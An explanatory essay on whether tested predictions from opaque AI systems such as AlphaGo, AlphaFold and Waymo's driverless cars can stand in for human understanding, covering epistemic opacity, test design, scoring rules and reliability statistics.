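# Can verified predictions replace human understanding of superhuman AI systems?

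## What is the difference between verifying a prediction and understanding it?

Some artificial intelligence systems now perform particular tasks better than any person, such as playing board games and predicting the shapes of proteins. Calling such a system "superhuman" describes only its performance on that task. Often nobody can fully explain how the system arrived at its output, but people can still test the output by running an experiment, waiting for the predicted event, or checking a proof with a program. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether successful prediction can replace understanding, and the question has become practical now that people act on what these systems produce.

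The best-known example comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's research company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes as a "policy network" that selected candidate moves and a "value network" that predicted the winner. In the second game AlphaGo played black, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Conventional teaching held that a shoulder hit that far from the edge was too generous, because it lets the opponent build a wide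 strip of territory along the side.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. Lee resigned after 211 moves. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo's estimate had favoured a win from about the middle of the game, when the professionals could not tell who was ahead.

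AlphaGo's win vindicated the move before the commentators could explain why it worked, though it is unclear how much. Hassabis calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, but that is DeepMind's description of its own system, and the result also depended on every other move by both players. Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), quotes one professional who attributed the defeat to mistakes Lee made when he was short of time. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have played at the same point after first making one exchange of stones. That is better evidence for the move than the result of the game because it tests the move on its own, but it doesn't explain why the move worked, since KataGo also relies on a neural network whose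 steps nobody can follow.

Fan Hui, the European champion who had been advising the AlphaGo team, told reporters that after about ten seconds he saw how the move connected with the black stones already on the board. That connection is one reason the move was good, but it doesn't explain how AlphaGo came to choose it.

### Four things that usually travel together

A *prediction* is a statement about a case whose result the predictor has not yet seen. Move 37 was a decision, but it came with a prediction that Black had good chances of winning from the resulting position. *Verification* means testing an output against something independent of the system, such as an experiment, a later event or a proof checker. An *explanation* is an account of why something is so, or of why a system gave the output it gave. Writers should specify which they mean, since Fan Hui could explain the move but not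 why the program chose it. *Understanding*, or comprehension, is a grasp of why something holds that lets a person say what would happen if conditions changed.

In much of science, verified predictions come with explanation and understanding. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with equations in four variables, which predicted the shape of the electrical signal. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion essay in The Transmitter, points out that the equations also explained the signal. Sodium flows in fast, potassium flows out slowly, and the interplay produces the spike. Someone who understands this can work out that a poison that blocks the sodium channels will prevent the spike. A student who has memorised the explanation but can't work this out has the explanation without understanding it.

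Ancient astronomy is the standard example of prediction without explanation. Babylonian astronomers knew that eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, and they used such cycles to predict when an eclipse was possible. For the Moon and planets, they worked out sequences of numbers that rise and fall by fixed steps. The surviving tablets give rules for calculating but don't describe what moves around what.

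Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, had a mechanism for planetary motion, but it was wrong. In his system each planet moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. With well-chosen sizes and speeds, these circles make the planet sometimes appear to stop and move backwards against the stars, as Mars does. Mars actually appears to do this because the Earth overtakes it. Astronomers used Ptolemy's system to predict planetary positions for more than a thousand years. But he had fitted each planet's circles to that planet's own record, so the system could not predict the motion of a body that nobody had yet tracked. Newton's law of gravitation applies to any body. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758. The comet came back on schedule, after Halley's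 death in 1742. For half a century, astronomers had a prediction and understood why it should hold, but could not yet verify it.

The Transmitter adds that predictive accuracy "barely improved" when Newton replaced Ptolemy. The essay gives no source for this, and it omits Johannes Kepler, whose planetary tables of 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones because he described the orbits as ellipses. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore came from a better description of the orbits. Newton explained why they are ellipses, and his explanation also applied to comets and tides. The essay's modern counterpart to Ptolemy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated orbits. It predicted future positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to output the forces at work, the implied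 law of gravity differed from one subset of the data to another.

A theory can also explain events that it cannot precisely predict. Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of slowly moving plates, explains the ring of earthquakes around the Pacific. Where two plates meet, they lock, strain builds up over decades or centuries, and then the fault slips. Seismologists can give rough odds of an earthquake in a region over the next thirty years, but nobody can give the day, place and size of the next great one. Geologists do not count this against the theory, because it also explains why the timing is so hard to predict. The timing depends on stresses and friction deep in the rock that nobody can measure well enough.

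### Why a network is opaque when anyone can read its weights

Paul Humphreys brought the term "epistemic opacity" into philosophy while writing about computer simulations. He observed in his 2004 book that most steps in many simulations "are not open to direct inspection and verification", a passage quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). Humphreys (2009) defined the term in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature the person is.

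Philosophers disagree about what the relevant elements are, and their disagreement reflects the difference between verification and understanding. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, take them to be the steps of the argument that justifies the result. A person who cannot survey those steps loses one kind of justification but might find another by testing. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the elements are whatever a person could cite to explain the output or some other part of the system. A person who lacks these elements lacks an explanation of the system, which testing the output will not supply.

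A review of the 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two reasons a computation may be opaque: it may run too fast for people to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links its inputs to its outputs. Neural networks have both problems. A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function. Anyone who has the file can look up any weight, and Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that such networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense. But a person doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to do a billion, and a language model with many billions of weights does more than a billion for each word it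 produces.

Someone who worked through all of a network's arithmetic for one input would confirm the output but still could not say why the network produced it. A program that calculates income tax may be very long, but a reader can follow it because its lines have purposes that its author could state, such as multiplying taxable income by a rate. Training sets a network's weights through a great many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, so nobody chose a weight of 0.0173 to stand for anything. Whatever rule the network follows is spread across a vast number of such weights. In Duede's account, people cannot know which algorithm a network implements because it took shape during training and no one wrote it down.

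The philosopher Kathleen Creel separates three levels at which a computation can be transparent: the high-level rule it follows, how the program realises that rule, and what happens when the program runs. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) uses her scheme to argue that trained networks lack transparency at the first two levels. A complete printout of weights and multiplications would record the run but would not make either of those levels transparent.

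Training itself looks much less mysterious. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program the procedure themselves. But *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys, in later work, counted relevant details of how training updates the network among the things people do not know. Both views can be right, because engineers know the rule for each adjustment but nobody has traced the whole series of adjustments that led AlphaGo's networks to favour a fifth-line shoulder hit.

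Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys' definition is too narrow and that an excess of computations is only part of what makes a simulation opaque. The tax program supports this objection, since it too may contain more steps than anyone would care to check. To allow for this, an *opaque system* can be defined as one whose steps from input to output no person can follow in a way that shows why the output came out as it did. Opacity of this kind differs from secrecy. A company that hides its code makes the code opaque to outsiders, but even the engineers cannot survey a current language model's steps in real time, as Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes. Opacity can also be temporary, because Humphreys defined it relative to a time as well as a person. *Interpretability* is the degree to which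 people can work out how a system produces its outputs, and also the name of the research that tries to increase it.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Even with perfect interpretability, people would understand the model but might still not understand what it models. A medieval astronomer could master every circle in Ptolemy's system and still be wrong about how the planets move. People can also learn about a subject from a model whose workings they can't see, as Go players did from AlphaGo. A professional quoted in Google's log said that after AlphaGo's games, people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad.

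Still, a model's opacity makes it harder to learn about the world from it. If nobody can tell what a group of weights does, nobody can check directly whether it corresponds to anything outside the network. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* draws this conclusion and rightly adds that it does not show the correspondence is missing. The Transmitter says that neuroscientists who fit large networks to brain recordings did not understand the brain before and now do not understand their model of it either. It places AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, in the same class. Writing from the perspective of people who build such systems, King (2026) says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a model can make valuable predictions without forming explanatory hypotheses.

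One way to try to close the gap between verifying a prediction and understanding it is to have the system, or a second program, explain the prediction afterward. Researchers call this a *post-hoc explanation*. It is *faithful* if it agrees with what the system actually computed, but a fluent explanation can be entirely unfaithful.

### Checking each output and relying on a track record

People use the word "verified" for two practices. *Checking each output* means verifying every output before anyone relies on it. A chemist does this by making and measuring every molecule a program proposes, and a mathematician does it by accepting machine-written proofs only after a proof checker has passed them. Relying on a *track record* means testing a sample of outputs and trusting the rest based on the results. A hospital might compare a program's readings of a thousand scans with biopsies, find that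 they agree, and let the program read the next scan without a biopsy.

How a program works hardly matters to a chemist who tests the molecules it proposes, since a useless molecule will fail in the laboratory. A hospital that relies on a system's success rate on a thousand scans must assume that the next patient's scan resembles those. A difference between the cases on which people tested a system and the cases on which they use it is called a *distribution shift*, and the system's record alone may not show that one has occurred.

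AlphaGo won its first three games against Lee, but the rest of the match showed the limits of relying on that record. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, and Lee won. In the fifth, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like another mistake, though Google wrote in its log that it "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won that game, but the win did not establish whether the move was good. A professional watching a strange move had little basis for deciding whether it was a good one, like move 37, or a mistake, like move 79.

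Checking every prediction would remove the doubt, provided the check tests the right thing, but this is often impractical. A test can take as much work as the system was supposed to save, or its result can arrive after someone has had to act. In the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, for example, the result came 174 moves after the move that puzzled commentators.

One position is that nobody needs to understand how a system reached its outputs if they keep passing independent tests and useful results follow. The opposing position is that verified predictions are not enough, because only a person who understands why a prediction holds can say when it will stop holding.

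## How can a system be tested without knowing how it works?

To test a system that nobody understands, people need a record of its predictions, correct answers from an independent source, and good reason to think those answers had not already reached the system. They don't need to inspect its weights. Most problems come from answers that leak to the system in advance, and test designs differ mainly in how well they prevent such leaks.

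The easiest and weakest test uses held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. A hospital with 10,000 scans and their biopsy results might train a program on 8,000 of them and test it on the other 2,000. A program that had only memorised its training scans would do badly on the rest, so a good score rules out memorisation, provided the two sets are separate. If one patient has scans in both, the program can score well by recognising the patient. A language model trained on much of the public web may have already seen the test questions and answers. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data *leakage*, and it can give a system a high score on a task it can't do.

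Held-out data also becomes a less reliable test the more it is reused. Suppose a hundred programs answer a hundred yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. The best of them will probably get more than 60 right. If a developer tries a hundred versions of a system on the same test set and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

Blind prediction is a stronger test, because the predictor commits to an answer before the correct one is released or even exists. Halley's forecast of his comet was one example, and a modern one is CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures that has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished but already measured or soon to be. Teams submit their predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. Unreleased structures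 can't leak into training data, and a fixed list of targets stops a team from making many predictions and showing only the successes. But CASP can only test predictions for proteins whose structures a laboratory has managed to measure, and biologists may also need predictions for proteins that nobody has been able to measure.

In a prospective experiment, the people running the test create the cases themselves. A chemist lets a program choose among a million molecules that nobody has made, then makes the top fifty and measures them. This tests the program on the kind of cases people will use it for, whereas old records mostly contain molecules that earlier chemists had some reason to make. It also exposes overrating that held-out data can miss, because molecules the program overrates are more likely to reach the top fifty. A careful chemist also makes some molecules that another method chose,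 and keeps the person taking the measurements from knowing which method chose each one. When the output is a decision that changes the outcome, such as whom to treat, a fair comparison usually needs a randomised trial.

### Scoring predictions that come as probabilities

Many systems give a probability, and a single outcome can seldom show that a probability was wrong. Someone with many forecasts can grade them with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for one forecast is the squared difference between the two, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average. A lower score is better.

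If a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight of them happen, each of the eight scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other two scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, so the average is 0.16. Someone who always says 50% averages 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who said 100% all ten times would average 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 for saying 80%.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes *q* and states *p*, the expected score is

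q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The squaring matters because scoring by the plain difference would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes 80% would then expect a score of 0.32 for reporting 80% and a better score, 0.20, for reporting 100%.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. A forecaster can be calibrated without being very useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 80% on half the mornings and 20% on the rest, and rain follows at those rates. This forecaster is also calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because the forecasts separate the days when rain is likely from the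 days when it isn't.

Ten forecasts reveal little about calibration. If the events a system rates at 80% really happen only 60% of the time, eight or more out of ten will still come true about one time in six. The Brier score is also nearly useless for rare failures, so testers have to count those instead. A system that puts the chance of a failure at zero when it is really one in a thousand worsens its expected score by only a millionth.

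### How much testing a reliability claim needs

If each trial of a system fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a system has run *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small *p*, so the bound is about 3/n. A system with a failure rate at or above the bound would complete *n* trials without a failure at most 5% of the time, but this does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

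Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the 1% claim requires 473 trials in total. If a program has read 1,000 scans without a mistake, the same confidence level still allows an error rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 mistakes in the next 100,000 scans.

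Aircraft makers need far lower rates than that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They first treated the software as a black box, which means testing it by running copies until one fails, without looking inside. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Even then, a single failure is a poor basis for estimating the rate.

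Fixing bugs as testing reveals them doesn't help enough. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend held, programmers would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

These figures depend on how many inputs the system handles, and a flight-control computer handles ten or more a second. A system that gets one input a day in use but can be tested on ten a second could meet the same standard after about 1.3 years of testing. But Butler and Finelli point out that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct. If checking each answer from a program that reads scans takes a biopsy, the testing would require millions of biopsies.

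Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after it passes a test without failing. If the program has run for *t* hours without failing, that person should give it an even chance of running another *t*. By the same formula, 1,000 failure-free hours justify 95% confidence about only the next 53. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must already have observed a billion, or have some other reason to trust the program.

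Bridge engineers understand the forces involved and can build in a margin, and a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 20. A program, by contrast, can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them. The best practical argument for understanding a system is probably that it lets engineers treat a test of one case as evidence about cases nobody tested.

But Littlewood and Strigini found that even people who know the design of complex software lack enough evidence to show that it is extremely reliable. They considered the developer's past successes, mathematical proofs and the use of several separately written versions. Separate versions tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Proofs apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match the real world. Combining all this evidence justified claims of higher reliability,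 but not as high as the most critical uses required. So requiring people to understand a system before relying on it doesn't guarantee extreme reliability either.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They denied having set the fixed numerical limit that some later writers had credited to them. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but they wrote that the doubt in such tests is about whether the testing software works and whether the method for judging answers is right.

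### What the driverless-car record establishes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the clean-run formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not show that driverless cars were safe.

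*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions use a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million, which comes from an exact formula. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety mailing list asked why RAND assumed only a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would already be in everyday use, so the public would be exposed to the risk while the evidence was being collected.

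Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars with the average driver of a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo calculates those drivers' crash rate from police reports and state mileage data, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

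| Crashes | Waymo, approximate | Expected from average human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals come from the standard calculation for rare events and treat the human rate as exactly known, so they leave out any error in the comparison.

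The main reason for caution is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety, though it uses federally required crash reports and publishes its data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, did its own comparison using about 50 million Waymo miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's figure. The rate of all crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

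Waymo's cars are newer than many human drivers' cars, but this explains very little of the difference in their injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features.

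The crash record now shows that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. Only an enormous error in the human benchmark could reverse that result. Waymo's largest known adjustment to the benchmark assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The record does not show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver, because nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers cover.

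The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. If nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo car, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate that RAND used. A single death would raise the bound to about 1.75. The comparison is also rough because the RAND figure covers all American roads. It would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious crashes were more deadly than human drivers, but that inference assumes the usual link between serious injuries and deaths, and the miles driven so far are not enough to prove it on their own.

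### The assumption behind every bound

All of these bounds assume that future cases resemble the tested ones and that the system does not change. The 3/n formula also treats each trial as an independent draw from the cases that will arise in use, so three hundred scans from thirty patients do not count as three hundred trials. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, so its record gives no bound for driving in snow. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against someone who deliberately looks for inputs that make a system fail, because that person isn't drawing cases at random.

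Developers also keep changing their systems. Applied strictly, the formula would restart the count after every update, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that only another long run without failures seems able to rule this out. Few developers discard the old record, and there is some reason to keep it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in Waymo's injury crashes at 7.1 million miles and 82% at 271.3 million. The reduction held steady as the fleet covered 38 times the distance, which is fair evidence that the typical update does no great harm, but it can't rule out a bad one. Waymo judges whether a new release is safe enough before releasing it, using a separate body of evidence that it calls a safety case rather than the crash comparison.

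## Does a tested prediction count as scientific knowledge if nobody can explain it?

A good track record can make it sensible to rely on a system, but philosophers disagree about whether its outputs then count as scientific knowledge. There is little dispute about tested outputs, and the harder question is about those that scientists use without testing, such as nearly all of AlphaFold's roughly 200 million predicted protein structures.

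### When scientists test what they use

Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which scientists establish whether it is true. The German chemist August Kekulé said that the benzene molecule's ring shape came to him in a dream about a snake eating its own tail. The dream wasn't evidence for the ring, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained the number of different compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms.

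Eamon Duede applies this distinction to neural networks. A network's output may suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then justify by ordinary means. The network's opacity doesn't matter here, because the scientists don't offer its output as the reason to believe the result.

One of Duede's two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if someone could deform one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same under such deformations. Some are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number calculated from a drawing of the knot. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Mathematicians suspected that the algebraic and geometric invariants were connected but didn't know how.

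In 2021 a group of mathematicians and DeepMind researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. The network was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance, so the signature and the geometric invariants were very probably connected. The group then measured how strongly the network's output responded to each input and found that three inputs mattered most. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that the slope and twice the signature differ by at most an amount that depends only on the knot's volume.

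Several large collections of knots agreed with the conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed knots that violated it, revised it, and proved that

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

for every knot K whose surrounding space has the type of geometry called hyperbolic. Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures how narrow the space becomes at its tightest, and c is a constant. The proof doesn't mention the network, so a mathematician can check it without knowing how the network made its predictions.

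Someone might object that measuring each input's influence made the network less opaque. Duede replies that the inputs were visible all along and that the group could have found the important ones by trying combinations. That is a good answer for the proof, but knowing which inputs mattered allowed the mathematicians to turn a successful prediction into a conjecture, so some interpretability did help with the discovery.

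Drug discovery can work in a similar way. In 2020 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by James Collins and Regina Barzilay trained a network on 2,335 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured. They then used it to rank about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. When they tested 99 of the highest-ranked compounds in the laboratory, 51 stopped the bacterium from growing. One of these, a former diabetes drug candidate that the group named halicin, also killed several drug-resistant bacteria and treated infections in mice.

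Almost half of the network's top candidates failed, but the group lost only the money it spent testing them. Testing the top candidates, however, provides little evidence about the good ones that a network misses. The group also tested the 63 compounds with the lowest scores, and two of them worked. It left thousands in between untested, so if the network had systematically underrated some class of antibiotic, these experiments might not have revealed it.

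### What people know about AlphaFold's accuracy

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratories had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew billions of amino acid sequences.

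AlphaFold 2, the version the paper describes, starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and looks up similar sequences in other organisms. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The network passes this information through 48 blocks of layers that refine an estimate of how each pair of amino acids is related. A further stage places the amino acids in space, and the program feeds the result back through the network several times. The designers chose this arrangement and built some geometry into it, but nobody can state the rule the trained network uses to get from a sequence to a shape.

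AlphaFold 2's main test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind contest in predicting protein structures. Teams typically have three weeks to submit a structure, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that most CASP targets are harder than a randomly chosen new structure. Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The measure excludes the worst-fitting 5% of each structure, so it can miss a short stretch that is badly wrong.

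CASP's main score penalizes small errors less. It averages the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 out of 1 on 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. DeepMind also tested it on 3,144 protein chains whose structures appeared after its training data ended, excluding chains that closely resembled its training examples. The median error was 1.46 ångströms over whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate sections that CASP scores.

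AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances to nearby atoms match the real ones. When DeepMind compared these scores with 10,795 measured chains, a chain with a confidence score of 90 had a true score of about 89 on average. The scores were less dependable for individual chains, with a correlation of 0.76. Still, a biologist can use the confidence score to decide which parts of a prediction to doubt without knowing how the network calculated it.

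*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with maps from X-ray crystallography. In this method, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into the map. The group made 102 high-quality maps without using the published models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, and the published models had 0.86. Correcting the predictions for overall bending and misplaced sections raised their average only to 0.67. The group had used AlphaFold predictions to help make the maps, but any resulting bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

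They also measured how far AlphaFold had placed each amino acid from its position in the published model:

| AlphaFold's confidence score | Median error, ångströms | Share of amino acids off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

For comparison, two measured structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.3 ångströms, so the most confident predictions have about twice that error. A structure that is excellent overall may also contain badly misplaced parts. Only 36% of amino acids in human proteins score above 90.

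The errors also affect parts of proteins that biologists care about. Each amino acid has a side chain, a group of atoms that sticks out from the backbone and often carries out the protein's chemical function. Terwilliger and colleagues found that 7% of the side chains predicted with at least moderate confidence clearly conflicted with the maps, versus 2% when they compared measured structures from different crystals. Of 733 amino acids that the original publications mentioned by name, 7% also conflicted with the maps.

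Whether these errors matter depends on how the structure will be used. Paul Adams, one of the study's authors, says in Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?* that the predictions are very useful for comparing whole proteins to study their evolution. But he says nothing replaces experimental data for working out how a drug would fit into a protein.

Many people use AlphaFold's predictions without measuring the structures themselves. In one project, chemists used its predicted structure of a protein called CDK20 to design possible drugs. They made seven of the molecules and found one that attached to the protein, which tested the predicted structure only indirectly. Other uses do test the prediction. Crystallographers often need an approximate structure before they can turn their X-ray data into a map, and *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which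 AlphaFold's predictions worked after every starting structure based on measured proteins had failed.

### Zakharova's trilemma

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that AlphaFold forces people to give up one of three plausible claims:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- A prediction that nobody has tested isn't scientific knowledge unless it follows in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are scientific knowledge.
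- Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, which means that no human knows it and no human has any way of getting access to it.

Biologists have no general theory of protein folding that would produce AlphaFold's predictions. So if its untested predictions are knowledge, and such knowledge requires a principle known to science, that principle must be in the network. But nobody can access it, which conflicts with the claim that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque.

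Someone who denies that AlphaFold produces knowledge can call its untested predictions hypotheses. DeepMind's own study of human proteins, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, calls them "actionable structural hypotheses". Zakharova objects that scientists use predicted and measured structures in the same way and that both can be wrong, so refusing to call the predictions knowledge makes no practical difference. It would also mean that scientists are building research on things that science doesn't know. But scientists do not always treat the two alike. Adams would rely on a measured structure to design a drug but not on a predicted one, and the errors his group found are a good reason for this.

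If a known theory were not required, a track record could turn an untested prediction into knowledge. Zakharova thinks this would be too generous. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets can know the odds without knowing that the ticket will lose. Similarly, a guru's predictions of which discoveries will win Nobel prizes would not be scientific knowledge, even if the guru had often been right. But astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory that predicts it.

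The lottery comparison isn't very convincing, because the odds are the same for every ticket and don't distinguish one from another. AlphaFold's prediction depends on each protein's sequence, and its confidence score separates better predictions from worse ones. A known theory also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is true. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict the position of Neptune, and astronomers found it there. He later used the same theory to predict a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists.

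Zakharova considers a weaker requirement, under which a prediction could also count as knowledge if it came from enough data through methods that reliably filter out errors. The objection is that this only restates AlphaFold's reliability, which both sides had already accepted. But they disagree about whether reliability is enough for knowledge.

Zakharova's own solution is to accept that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. It relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social institution. On this view, a result counts as knowledge if it takes the form of a claim, has passed through procedures that tend to remove errors, and can be used in further research or decisions. No individual has to have it in mind, so a fact in a library book is part of scientific knowledge even when nobody remembers it.

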